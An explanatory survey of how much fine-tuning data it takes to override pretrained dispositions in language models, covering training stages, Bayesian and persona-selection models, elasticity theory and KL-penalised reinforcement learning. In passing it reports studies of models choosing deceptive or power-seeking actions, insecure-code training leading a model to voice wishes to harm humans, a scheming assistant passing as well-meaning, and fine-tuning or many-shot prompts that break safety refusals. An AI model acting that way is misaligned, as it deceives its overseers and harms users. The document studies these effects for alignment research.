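# How much fine-tuning data it takes to override a pretrained disposition

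## What a pretrained disposition is and how an override is measured

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of its development, the model learns to predict the next token in a corpus of trillions of tokens. Smaller stages, together called post-training, then turn it into an assistant that answers questions and declines some requests. Pretraining also leaves the model with tendencies that nobody chose, called pretrained dispositions. A model may lean to one side of a political question, go along with whatever a user asserts, or continue a story about an AI system by having it turn on its makers. Developers rely on post-training to change the dispositions they do not want. How much post-training that takes has to be measured,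 and the result depends a good deal on what counts as a change and how the data is counted.

### Disposition, knowledge and skill

A disposition is a tendency to behave one way across many inputs. Suppose a user insists that Sydney is the capital of Australia. The model needs knowledge to recognize that the capital is Canberra, and skill to explain this in fluent French. Its tendency to correct such mistakes or go along with them is a disposition. A model can have the knowledge and the skill and still go along with the user, so a wrong answer alone isn't enough to tell whether the cause is knowledge, skill or disposition.

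*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the distinction a mathematical form. The chance of success on a task rises steadily with skill. A disposition, which the paper calls a "propensity", helps only within a certain range, and too much or too little of it causes failure. The paper's example is a system with a preference for red that must pick the pot holding more money. If the red pot has $100 and the blue one $101, a slight preference for red is enough to make it choose wrongly. If the blue pot has $200, only a strong preference will. The same disposition can therefore affect the result of one test and not another, without any change in the model.

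A model's behaviour also depends on its prompt. *EigenBench* (2025) compared five models under each of five persona instructions, such as "utilitarian" or "corporate", and attributes 79% of the variation in scores to the persona and 21% to the underlying model. That is decent evidence that models have tendencies of their own, but an instruction can outweigh them. Definitions in this field therefore hold the prompt fixed. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) defines an "alignment prior" as the distribution of aligned and misaligned behaviours that a model draws from when a prompt casts it as a particular persona. More generally, a model's prior is the set of probabilities it gives to possible behaviours before the later training under study begins.

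### The training stages and their sizes

Two fully open projects publish the whole sequence. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes models from the Allen Institute for AI, and *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) describes a newer and larger family from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence.

| Stage | Training material | Olmo 3 Think | K2-Horizon, largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
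| Pretraining | Web text, code, papers | Up to 5.9 trillion tokens | 15.1 trillion tokens |
| Midtraining | Selected and synthetic text | 100 billion tokens, then 50–100 billion of long documents | About 1.9 trillion tokens |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Prompts with the answers wanted | About 2.27 million examples, two passes | 330 billion tokens |
| Preference training | Pairs of better and worse answers | 200,000 pairs, one pass | No separate stage |
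| Reinforcement learning | Prompts with scored answers | About 105,000 prompts | Five specialist runs, before fine-tuning |

Midtraining uses the same next-token objective as pretraining but trains on different text. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it for a phase shorter than pretraining but longer than the training that follows. In practice, midtraining data can overlap with post-training data. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instruction data and worked reasoning in midtraining, and the K2 Team included agent transcripts in chat format. A tendency found in a model before any post-training may therefore come partly from chat-like data.

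Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on example prompts paired with desired answers, usually computing the loss only on the answer tokens. SFT datasets used to be small. The K2 Team used 330 billion tokens for SFT, which is more than Olmo 3's entire midtraining but only about 2% of the tokens the team's own model had already been trained on.

Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one marked as better. The usual method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, using the model's starting probabilities as the baseline. What the model learns depends on how the two answers differ. Ettinger and colleagues took the better answers from a model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and the worse ones from a model with 0.6 billion, so their pairs mainly contrast good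 reasoning with bad.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers and a program or a second model scores them. In the version used for Olmo 3, the model produces a group of answers to each prompt, and training makes the answers that beat the group's average more likely. Ettinger and colleagues discard any group whose answers all get the same score, because it provides no training signal. RL can't reinforce an alternative to a pretrained disposition when the disposition is so strong that the alternative never appears among the sampled answers.

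Any of these methods can adjust all of a model's parameters or only a small share. Low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them. A 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix has 16.8 million parameters. A rank-16 addition to it is the product of two smaller matrices with 131,072 parameters in total, or 0.8% as many. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) say the share is usually under 1% of a model's parameters.

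### What one gradient step does to the probabilities

Training is a long series of small corrections called gradient steps. Before it outputs probabilities, the model computes a score for each possible next token, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. Under SFT, the push on each score is the gap between the target and the current prediction:

Δzᵢ = η (yᵢ − pᵢ)

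Here zᵢ is the score of token i, pᵢ is its current probability, yᵢ is 1 for the token in the training example and 0 for every other token, and η sets the step size. The formula simplifies by treating the scores as if training changed them directly, but its general form is right.

In a simple example, a prompt has only two possible continuations, one that corrects the user and one that agrees, and the model corrects 10% of the time. With a deliberately large η of 1, three successive training steps on a correcting example raise that to 40%, 69% and 81%. Each step changes the scores less than the last because the gap between the probability of correcting and 100% shrinks. If the model initially corrects only 0.1% of the time, the same three steps raise that to 0.7%, 5% and 26%. The first step moves the scores slightly further than it did in the first case, but the behaviour barely changes. *Alignment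 Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) shows that, in general, the change in behaviour includes a factor equal to the probability of the wanted behaviour times the probability of the unwanted one, and that product is tiny when either is close to zero. Training can therefore be weakening a strong prior even when the behaviour has hardly changed.

Real training changes weights that all prompts share, so training on one prompt can change the responses to others. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) splits the effect of one example on another into the prediction gap above, a measure of how similar the two inputs are to the network, and a normalising term. With handwritten digits, one training step on a "4" shifted the network's predictions for a "9", which looks similar, but barely changed those for a "0". The same analysis extends to SFT, DPO and RL on language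 models. A disposition covers many inputs, so how far a few examples can shift it depends on whether the network treats those inputs as similar. For example, corrections about geography will change answers about medicine only if the model treats both as cases of a user being wrong.

### Three meanings of "override"

In the weakest sense, an override means that the behaviour is absent on a test. In a stronger sense, it means that the behaviour stays absent after further training. In the strongest sense, it means that the internal representation (the pattern of activity that supports the behaviour) is gone.

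A hypothetical assistant shows how the three senses of override can lead to different conclusions. Before fine-tuning, it goes along with a user's factual mistake on 80 of 100 test prompts. Its developers train it on 2,000 examples of polite correction, and the count drops to 2, which is an override in the first sense. They then train it on 10,000 customer-service dialogues that involve no factual mistakes, and the count rises to 30, so the override is only partial in the second sense. Finally, they fit a probe, a simple classifier that reads the network's internal activity, and find that it can still identify the prompts on which the original model would have given in, as accurately as before fine-tuning. Training on 40 examples of agreement then brings the count back to 80, while a comparison model that never had the habit needs 1,500 examples to reach that count, so there has been no override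 in the third sense.

Each sense has its own problem. Absence on a test is reliable evidence only if the test is good. Tice and colleagues put every multiple-choice question to their models in eight formats, with the answers in both orders, because wording and order alone can shift a choice. *Disposition Distillation at Small Scale* (2026) describes large initial gains from training dispositions into small models, including 15.3 points on the coding test HumanEval. A second check showed that the gains were artefacts of the evaluation, and the paper drafted to report them was withheld. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) raises the more basic objection that outputs on a test cannot settle what the underlying disposition is. It proposes pushing a model off its usual behaviour, releasing it, and seeing whether it comes back, which is close to the second sense of override.

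Durability, the second sense, means little unless we specify the further training. Training on unrelated data is a very different test from training on data that demonstrates the old behaviour, because a model can learn any behaviour afresh from data that demonstrates it. Some researchers propose that fine-tuned models drift back towards their pretraining distribution, a tendency they call elasticity. Huang and colleagues found that later fine-tuning reversed trained behaviour in their experiments, but that models relearned the behaviour faster than they had first learned it. Evidently, both the original and the trained behaviour leave traces after they disappear.

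The third sense is difficult to measure because a probe can find information that the network no longer uses, and fast relearning is informative only when compared with a control that never had the behaviour. The distinction is still worth making. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a small bilingual model on English alone, and it stopped producing French long before its internal representations of French decayed.

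### Units, and why raw counts do not compare

Studies report the amount of later training in examples, tokens or gradient steps, as a share of the training mix, or as a ratio of later to earlier data. Converting between these measures requires further details.

Examples vary most in size. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) used a fine-tuning set of about 100,000 records of an agent at work, averaging 45,000 tokens each, or 4.5 billion tokens in total. Tice and colleagues used about twenty times as many examples, 2.15 million conversations, but processed fewer tokens, about 4 billion, even though they ran the conversations through their model twice.

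The number of gradient steps depends on batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each update. In *Closing the Loop* (2026), 100,000 pretraining steps at 2,097,152 tokens each make about 210 billion tokens. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) used the same batch size for about 100 million tokens of instruction training, which works out to 48 steps; the smaller batch size of its midtraining stage would have given 384. SFT batches tend to be small, so SFT often makes a substantial number of updates even when its token count can look negligible beside that of midtraining. The OLMo 2 recipe described in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) takes 23,852 steps for 50 billion midtraining tokens and about 6,700 steps for one pass over 861,812 SFT examples at 128 per batch.

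When material is blended into a larger training stage, its amount can be given as a share of the mix. Tice and colleagues made synthetic documents about AI behaviour roughly 1% of pretraining, which still came to 5 billion tokens. Ettinger and colleagues included 290 prompts about the model's own identity among 2.27 million SFT prompts, or one in 7,800. Vergara-Browne and colleagues instead measure the length of the shortest program that adapts a given model to a task. They found that 151-kilobyte programs brought strong performance on some tasks, though these were skills such as mathematics and translation rather than dispositions.

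Even when two studies measure data in the same unit, each example can change the model by a different amount. The learning rate scales every update. Luo and colleagues point out that with Adam, the standard optimiser, a parameter with a steady gradient moves a distance proportional to the learning rate times the number of steps, so ten steps at one rate move it as far as one step at ten times that rate. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* uses a rate of 0.00001 for the stages that update all parameters and 0.0001 for the low-rank stage. Even this tenfold difference is hard to interpret, because the two rates apply to different sets of weights. The number of passes over the data also varies. *daVinci-Dev* (2026) reports one pass over its midtraining data and five over its SFT data.

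The hardest factor to quantify is how directly the data contradicts the disposition. If the disposition is to go along with mistaken users, a thousand examples of the assistant correcting them contradict it in every answer, while a million examples of correct Python may not contradict it at all.

The size of a fine-tuning run relative to pretraining depends heavily on the unit used. For example, 1,000 examples of 500 tokens each contain 500,000 distinct tokens, or one part in 2 million of a trillion-token pretraining run. If the model sees each example three times, it processes 1.5 million tokens, or one part in about 670,000. At 128 examples per batch, the three passes take 24 steps, while pretraining at 2,097,152 tokens per step takes about 477,000, a ratio of about one in 20,000. The ratios by distinct tokens and by steps differ by a factor of about 100, and none of the three ratios accounts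 for the learning rate.

Fine-tuning often works even though it is tiny on any of these scales. Vergara-Browne and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which 1,000 examples taught a pretrained model to follow instructions well, a change that shows on nearly every prompt. Huang and colleagues cite studies in which small amounts of harmful data, and sometimes harmless data, broke a model's trained refusals. In *Kimi-Dev* (2025), 2,000 input-output pairs were enough to bring out a bug-fixing ability that the model had gained from up to 150 billion tokens of midtraining.

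The main result of Tice and colleagues contrasts with these. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens, with and without the 1% of documents showing AI systems behaving well, then gave them all the same 4 billion tokens of SFT and 270,000 preference pairs. Afterwards, the model pretrained without those documents chose the misaligned action on 34% of questions, and the model pretrained with them did so on 9%. Four billion tokens is several thousand times the dose in the worked conversion, and it did not close the gap. But the safety examples in that post-training dealt mostly with toxic content and dangerous requests, while the questions asked about deception and the pursuit of power. The difference may have persisted because pretraining made the dispositions hard to override, or because very little of the later data contradicted them.

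## Mathematical models of the prior against later data

A thousand examples can be enough to make a pretrained model follow instructions, but four billion tokens of fine-tuning did not close the gap between Tice and colleagues' models. Whether either result is surprising depends on how much later data we expect to need to offset a given amount of earlier data. Estimates from several simple mathematical models range from a handful of examples to nearly a million, so it matters a good deal which of them resembles real fine-tuning.

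### Counting observations

The simplest model treats training as a tally. Suppose a language model has met some kind of situation 1,000,000 times during pretraining. The text went on to show behaviour A in 990,000 cases and behaviour B in the other 10,000, so the model gives A a probability of 99%. Fine-tuning then adds n cases of B and none of A:

P(B) = (10,000 + n) / (1,000,000 + n)

B reaches 50% when n is 980,000 and 99%, a full reversal, when n is 98 million. The required n grows in proportion to the number of pretraining cases. With ten times as many pretraining cases in the same proportions, B would reach 50% when n is 9.8 million.

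The tally gives almost exactly the same answer as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence, if every case is an independent draw from one process with a fixed but unknown frequency. But if language models learned this way, post-training would hardly work. Olmo 3's fine-tuning set has about 2.27 million examples. If pretraining had included 100 million cases in the same 99-to-1 proportions, a fine-tuning set of that size made up entirely of examples of B would raise B's probability only from 1% to about 3%.

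One reason the tally fails is that gradient descent weights recent data more heavily. In a tally, the case that follows N earlier ones moves the estimate by 1/(N + 1) of the gap between prediction and outcome, so the millionth case barely changes it. In gradient descent, the size of the correction depends on the learning rate, which developers choose separately for each training stage. If every case closed a thousandth of the gap, 683 cases of B would lower the probability of A from 99% to 50%, whether pretraining had supplied a million cases or a billion. This independence from pretraining volume matters more than the exact figure, which would differ because real updates act on scores and not directly on probabilities.

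The tally also has a separate count for each kind of situation, whereas a network uses the same weights for all of them, so one example can change its answers in many situations. A thousand fine-tuning examples can therefore override a million pretraining cases by changing a feature that those cases share.

### Selecting among hypotheses

Suppose instead that the uncertainty is about which of several processes is producing the text. One hypothesis is that the speaker goes along with mistaken users (A), and its rival is that the speaker corrects them (B). Bayes' rule then multiplies the odds once for every example:

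odds of B to A after n examples = (prior odds of B to A) × Lⁿ

L is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier each example is under B than under A. With prior odds of a million to one against B and examples ten times likelier under B, six examples bring the odds to even, because 10⁶ is a million. The number of examples needed for other values follows from the same formula:

| Likelihood ratio of each example | Prior odds 99 to 1 against | A million to 1 against | A trillion to 1 against |
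|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| 2 | 7 | 20 | 40 |
| 1.1 | 49 | 145 | 290 |
| 1.01 | 462 | 1,389 | 2,777 |

An override takes about six times as many examples if the prior odds rise from 99-to-1 to a trillion-to-1, and more than 200 times as many if the likelihood ratio per example falls from 10 to 1.01. Examples that are equally likely under both hypotheses have no effect, however many there are.

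Both calculations use Bayes' rule and differ only in whether the uncertain quantity is the frequency of a behaviour or the kind of speaker. In the selection model, a tiny dataset can override a strong prior and a huge one can fail to, so the model is at least consistent with both of the results that opened this section. It assumes that examples are independent evidence, but a thousand paraphrases of one conversation provide far less evidence than a thousand different conversations.

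### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), from the AI company Anthropic, applies a version of this idea to language models. It starts from the point that predicting human text requires modelling the people in it. To continue a story about two rival colleagues, for example, a network has to keep track of what each of them wants, so pretraining leaves it able to simulate many characters, or personas. Formally, the persona selection model treats the result of pretraining as a probability distribution over personas, including hypotheses about what the "Assistant" in a chat transcript is like. Each post-training example is evidence that raises the weight of hypotheses that predicted the assistant's answer and lowers the weight of the others.

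After post-training, a model still has a distribution over personas, and the prompt can shift it again. Marks and colleagues use this to explain why a long prompt full of examples of compliance can make a model stop refusing. On their account, post-training usually suppresses a disposition without erasing it, because the unwanted persona keeps some probability and the network can still simulate it.

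A disposition should take the least data to instil when it belongs to a character that is common in pretraining text and the training examples are ones that few other characters would produce. A polite and knowledgeable helper is a common character in this sense, and so are some villains. Marks and colleagues cite experiments by Betley and colleagues in which training a model to write insecure code led it to express a wish to harm humans, presumably because a person who sabotages code is more likely than others to be malicious.

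Characters that seldom appear in text should take more fine-tuning data to instill. Marks and colleagues give the examples of characters who are comfortable with being shut down or modified, are uncertain about their own nature, manage without lasting memory, or coordinate with many copies of themselves. They recommend adding such characters to the pretraining data instead of relying on post-training alone. Traits that usually occur together should also be hard to separate, unless the training examples are chosen to separate them. In inoculation prompting, for example, developers keep the insecure code in the training data but change the prompt so that the user asks for it. The answer is then evidence of obedience rather than malice, and the broad misalignment does not appear.

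In a third case, overriding a disposition takes a lot of data because the training examples give little evidence for or against it. This may be true of the refusals that Tice and colleagues used in post-training. A well-meaning assistant and a scheming one that wanted to look well-meaning would both decline a toxic request. The likelihood ratio of such examples may therefore be close to 1, which would explain why millions of conversations left a gap. This is an interpretation, since nobody has measured the ratio.

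The model's main weakness is the lack of measurement. In a discussion of *the persona selection model* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter argues that it could have explained the opposite results just as well, because most people who write insecure code are careless, not malicious, and the theory would also have fit if the trained models had stayed benign. A co-author of the post replied that the training examples were egregious, with vulnerabilities inserted for no apparent reason, and that around a sixth of them made files accessible to every user without being asked. The co-author also cited a cleaner case, in which models trained to use nineteenth-century bird names went on to claim that the United States has 38 states. The commenter conceded that this case is harder to explain away but still wanted predictions made in advance. That request seems right for data quantities. Without independent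 estimates of the prior odds and the likelihood ratios, the model can rank dispositions as needing less or more data, but a developer can't use it to decide whether to collect fifty examples or fifty thousand.

Another commenter says that fine-tuning approximates Bayesian reasoning, but with settings that make each new document count as more evidence than a pretraining document did, unless developers mix pretraining data back in. A third proposes that two quantities matter: how common a persona is, and how close it is to the network's current state as gradient descent moves through the weights. Closeness has no counterpart in Bayes' rule, where the order of the evidence makes no difference. To measure both quantities, the commenter suggests training a model on documents about two invented assistants, John and Sam, who share one hobby and differ in the others, then teaching the model the shared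 hobby. The experiment would test how many more documents about John than Sam it takes before the model reliably picks up John's other hobbies.

Marks and colleagues themselves think the strict version, in which fine-tuning only conditions a predictive model, is somewhat too strong. In one of their tests, the model completes a user's sentence about a coin flip that will decide between a task the model prefers and one it is averse to. In their main example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the preferred outcome 88% of the time and the other 1% of the time. Over many variants, the pretrained version typically chose each outcome about half the time. Predicting a coin flip gives no reason to favour either outcome, so post-training must have changed something beyond the assistant's character. They also expect much larger post-training runs to teach more from scratch and make the finished model less like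 the pretrained one. However, they hadn't noticed the persona model becoming a worse guide during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

### The elasticity theorem

Neither of these models includes elasticity, the proposed drift back towards the pretraining distribution. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) call a fine-tuned model elastic if a simple procedure can return it to roughly its earlier behaviour using far less data than the fine-tuning took. They also offer a theorem about why elasticity should exist.

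The theorem treats a language model as a program for compressing files. If the model gives a token probability p, an ideal code stores it in −log₂ p bits, so a token given 50% takes one bit and a token given 0.1% takes about ten. Better predictions make the compressed files shorter, so minimising the training loss amounts to minimising file length. Ji and colleagues simplify text to sequences of 0s and 1s and arrange all the responses in a dataset as a branching tree, with a probability at each node. They assume that a model captures the top d layers of the tree exactly, that d increases with model size, and that the model stores each response in pieces of length d. When several datasets are combined, the probability at each node is the average of their separate probabilities, weighted by dataset size.

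The compression rate γ is the compressed length divided by the original length. To compare datasets, the theorem uses a normalised rate, γ − log M, where M is the number of end points in the cut-off tree, and a smaller value means a better fit. One version of the paper has the sign reversed, log M − γ, which contradicts its own description of smaller as better. The project page from Peking University has the consistent sign and gives the theorem in this form:

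dγₐ/dl = Θ(−k · dγₚ/dl), with dγₚ/dl < 0 and dγₐ/dl > 0

Here γₐ and γₚ are the normalised rates on the alignment data and the pretraining data, and Θ means "equal up to a constant factor". The pretraining data is k times the size of the alignment data, where k is very large. A further dataset, the perturbation, is l times the size of the alignment data, where l is small. As the perturbation grows, the fit to the pretraining data improves slightly, while the fit to the alignment data worsens about k times as fast. The theorem assumes that the probabilities in each dataset follow a Pareto distribution, a heavy-tailed curve in which a few items have much of the weight, and that the alignment data and the perturbation each resemble a different slice of the pretraining data.

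A toy case shows where the factor k comes from. The pretraining data contains three equally common kinds of answer, the alignment data contains only the second kind, and the perturbation contains only the third. The pretraining data is 1,000 times as large as the alignment data, and the perturbation is a tenth as large as the alignment data. Adding the perturbation to the pool lowers the probability of the second kind from 33.400% to 33.397%. Storing an alignment answer then takes about 0.00014 more bits, while storing a pretraining answer takes about 0.00000013 fewer bits on average, a change roughly a thousandth as large. The pretraining change is so small because pretraining data makes up nearly the whole pool. The pooled probabilities are therefore already close to the best fit for that data, and small shifts near a best fit have almost no effect on the number of bits needed.

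In the toy case, the alignment data itself raised the second kind of answer only from 33.33% to 33.40%. Data that makes up a thousandth of a pool has about a thousandth of the influence, as in the counting model. The theorem compares two very small rates of change, so a large ratio between them doesn't mean that the alignment data loses its effect quickly in absolute terms. The pool also can't represent training order, because the theorem describes a model trained on everything together, whereas real alignment data comes last and can make a rare behaviour nearly universal.

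Ji and colleagues compare the result to two springs joined end to end. A pull stretches both with the same force, and the stiffer one stretches less. Dataset size plays the part of stiffness, and the change in the divergence between the model's distribution and the dataset's plays the part of the stretch:

F ∝ |Dᵢ| · ΔD_KL

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The spring analogy captures the inverse relation between size and change but misleads about recovery, because a fine-tuned model does not change without further training, whereas a stretched spring returns when released. In the theorem, the model returns because of the perturbation, which is assumed to resemble part of the pretraining data.

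### How Ji and colleagues tested it

They first tested whether it is easier to train a model back toward an earlier state than forward to a later one. They fine-tuned three Llama models, with 7, 8 and 13 billion parameters, on three datasets covering general instructions, truthfulness and safety. They split each dataset into three equal parts and saved a checkpoint after training on each part. They then trained an earlier checkpoint on answers written by a later one (forward), and a later checkpoint on answers written by an earlier one (inverse). Training loss was lower in the inverse direction in all 27 comparisons, by 0.0002 to 0.096, on losses of roughly 0.15 to 0.32.

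The results are impressively consistent, but their cause is less clear. Training loss depends on how predictable the answers are as well as on how much the model must change, and earlier checkpoints may write more predictable answers. A later checkpoint has also passed through the earlier one's state, which could make it easier to return there even if the model has no special tendency to revert to its pretrained behavior.

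In the second experiment, which is closer to the practical question, Ji and colleagues trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 or 10,000 positive examples, then on 100, 200, 500, 1,000 or 2,000 negative ones. The positive and negative examples were favourable and unfavourable film reviews in one task, and safe and unsafe answers to users in the other. Models with more positive training scored higher at first, but their scores fell faster under a small amount of negative training and ended up lower. The decline then slowed. Ji and colleagues interpret the fast phase as a rebound towards the pretraining distribution and the slow phase as resistance to leaving it.

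When the test was repeated on Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the larger models' performance declined faster at first and more slowly later. More pretraining produced the same pattern in checkpoints of TinyLlama, a small open model, taken at 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 trillion tokens, and in a supplementary test between 0.1 and 1.0 trillion. The effect also appeared when DPO replaced SFT in the second stage, and when the negative examples came first and the positive ones second.

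These results are decent evidence that a few hundred contrary examples can undo much of what several thousand taught, at least for the sentiment and safety of short texts. They are weaker evidence for a pull towards pretraining, because the negative examples teach the negative behaviour directly. The comparison of model sizes covers only a 14-fold range. Elasticity also appeared in a single check on a 72-billion-parameter model, but one model isn't enough to establish a trend. TinyLlama's later checkpoints are also better language models, so the effect of data volume is hard to separate from the effect of model quality.

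Ji and colleagues acknowledge that the theory gives no threshold. They leave open how much training data it takes for elasticity to appear, and they leave a quantitative analysis of how it grows with model size to future work. They also haven't tested the theory across a whole pretraining and alignment process. The theorem therefore can't be used to convert a ratio of dataset sizes into the number of examples that would make an override last.

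### Later accounts of rebound

Huang and colleagues offer an explanation of rebound that includes training steps. They split the effect of an SFT step into two parts, one from the target and one from the model's current prediction. The target part is a driving force, which depends on the new data. The prediction part is a rebound force, which depends only on the model's present state and opposes whichever behaviour currently dominates. A measure of similarity between the training example and the test prompt weights both. In the simplest case, where every token resembles only itself, the rebound force is

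−P₊ · Σ(q₊)² + P₋ · Σ(q₋)²

P₊ and P₋ are the probabilities of wanted and unwanted behaviour, and q₊ and q₋ are the distributions over tokens within each. The sum of squared token probabilities is large when a behaviour always takes the same form, so fine-tuning should remove refusal more easily from a model that has learned one stock refusal than from a model that can refuse in many ways.

This formula has no term for pretraining. If it is right, a trained behaviour is easy to reverse because it is dominant and narrow, and the reversal should work in both directions. It did in the experiments, where models trained to be safe lost much of their safety when trained on unsafe answers, and models trained to misbehave recovered after a few steps on benign data. To vary narrowness, Huang and colleagues made four safety datasets, ranging from a single fixed template to answers in many styles. Models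 trained on the narrower sets lost their safety faster from the same starting level, even when the second stage used ordinary instructions unrelated to safety. This control, which the main tests of Ji and colleagues lack, suggests that at least some of the decline doesn't require contrary examples.

Rebound was rapid however long the first stage had lasted. The elasticity theory also leaves out a second effect. Among models brought back to the same score, those with more first-stage training relearned the behaviour faster. A mathematical model of the prior against later data therefore has to include some information about training history as well as the current probabilities. Huang and colleagues' mathematics holds for small updates with a fairly stable similarity measure. They couldn't measure the two forces directly in models of this size, so their experiments support only its qualitative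 predictions.

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, apply the elasticity idea to individual examples. They took three sets of 3,000 from 15,000 harmless instruction examples, one with the largest gradients, one with gradients near the median, and one chosen at random. They fine-tuned two chat models on each set and measured how often harmful prompts succeeded afterward.

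| Model | Before fine-tuning | Median gradients | Random | Largest gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.1% | 5.8% | 12.7% | 18.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 4.9% | 9.8% | 15.1% |

All three sets had the same number of examples, but the large-gradient set raised the success rate of harmful prompts about four times as much as the median set in Qwen, measured in percentage points, and seven times as much in Llama. It also left the models closer to their pretrained distributions, with a KL divergence of 0.14 against 0.18 for the median set in Qwen and 0.51 against 0.68 in Llama, which fits elasticity. But many of the large-gradient examples were terse answers, unlike the chat models' usual wordy ones, and learning to be terse may make a model resemble its pretrained version for reasons unrelated to safety. When Bach and colleagues checked whether the gradients of those examples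 pointed back towards the pretrained weights, they found correlations of only 0.18 to 0.41, and only in the final layer.

### Reward training with a penalty for drift

Reinforcement learning often includes a term that explicitly protects the prior. The model gains reward for good answers and pays a penalty for moving away from its starting distribution p₀. Training maximises

J(p) = Σ p(x) r(x) − β Σ p(x) log(p(x)/p₀(x))

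Here x is a complete answer, r(x) is its reward, and the second sum is the KL divergence from p₀. The coefficient β sets how much reward it takes to justify a given departure. The distribution that maximises J has a simple form:

p*(x) = p₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof that p* is the unique maximum of J. Solving the formula for the reward gives r(x) = β log(p*(x)/p₀(x)) + β log Z. Substituting this into J gives β log Z minus β times the KL divergence between p and p*. The first term doesn't depend on p, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when p equals p*.

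For two behaviours whose answers earn rewards r_A and r_B, Z cancels:

new odds of B to A = old odds of B to A × exp((r_B − r_A)/β)

If A starts at 99%, bringing B to even odds takes a reward gap of β × ln 99, or about 4.6β. Bringing B to 99% takes twice that, about 9.2β. If the prior odds are a million to one against B, reaching even odds takes about 13.8β. These figures don't depend on the number of training examples, which affects how close training gets to the optimum but not where the optimum lies. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and β is 0.5, the largest possible gap multiplies B's odds by 7.4. That lowers A from 99% only to about 93%, and further training on the same objective won't take it lower.

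*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that the formula is Bayes' rule, with p₀ as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. This matches the selection model, except that the developer sets the strength of the evidence directly through the reward and β. Without the penalty, the optimum puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer or answers, however unlikely they were at the start. The paper cites several text-generation studies in which maximising reward made outputs less fluent and more repetitive. The penalty prevents this collapse, but it preserves unwanted dispositions along with fluency. When SFT comes first, p₀ is normally the fine-tuned model, so the penalty preserves both what SFT changed and what it left alone.

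It is uncertain how well the optimum describes real training. Korbak and colleagues note that their account doesn't explain the observation that reward rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, and that it offers little guidance on choosing settings. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), explicit penalties often make little practical difference compared with stopping once the divergence reaches a chosen limit. In that case, the length of training determines how far the model moves, and the amount of data matters again.

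When the wanted behaviour is rare, the amount of data also matters because RL can reinforce only what the model samples. The formula multiplies the old probability, so a behaviour that starts at exactly zero stays there, while one that starts at one in a million can in principle reach even odds. But a run of 100,000 answers has only about a one-in-ten chance of including the one-in-a-million behaviour at all.

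## Small experiments in which the prior is known exactly

In a small enough experiment, researchers can control both the prior odds and the likelihood ratios, which nobody knows for a commercial chat model. They choose the pretraining data and the fine-tuning data, then train many models to see how much fine-tuning data it takes to offset the pretraining data.

### Pretraining words against fine-tuning examples

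Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, ran a large experiment of this kind on RoBERTa, an encoder model that reads a whole sentence and, after fine-tuning, labels it instead of writing a reply. They tested which rule RoBERTa would learn when two rules fit the fine-tuning data equally well. In one task, every sentence labelled 1 has a main verb ending in "-ing" and contains the word "the", while sentences labelled 0 have neither. A model can get every label right by using grammar to find the main verb and checking its ending (the linguistic rule) or by looking for "the" (the surface rule). Pairing four linguistic features with five surface features gave 20 such tasks.

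The test sentences have one feature without the other, so the two rules always give opposite answers. Warstadt and colleagues then compute a linguistic bias score, which is the Matthews correlation between the model's answers and the answers under the linguistic rule:

LBS = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN))

TP and TN are the numbers of correct 1s and 0s, and FP and FN are the numbers of incorrect 1s and 0s. A model that always follows the linguistic rule scores 1, and one that always follows the surface rule scores −1. A model that follows the linguistic rule on 75 of every 100 sentences with each label scores 0.5.

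They pretrained three models on each of four corpora, with 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words, and added the published RoBERTa model, which was pretrained on about 30 billion. Each of the 13 models went through 267 fine-tuning runs, or 3,471 in all. In some runs, a small share of the 10,000 training sentences were "inoculating" examples, in which the two features predicted different labels and the actual label followed the linguistic rule.

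| Pretraining words | Behaviour with no inoculating examples | Where the linguistic rule overtakes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | Surface rule | Switch still incomplete at 1% (100 examples) |
| 10 million | Surface rule | Between 0.3% and 1% (30 to 100) |
| 100 million | Surface rule | Between 0.3% and 1% (30 to 100) |
| 1 billion | Surface rule | Between 0.1% and 0.3% (10 to 30) |
| About 30 billion | Mixed, often linguistic | Already partway through the switch |

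Increasing the pretraining data a hundredfold, from 10 million to 1 billion words, cut the number of inoculating examples needed to very roughly a third. The tested shares of inoculating examples were so far apart that the true reduction could be by a factor of anywhere from just above 1 to 10.

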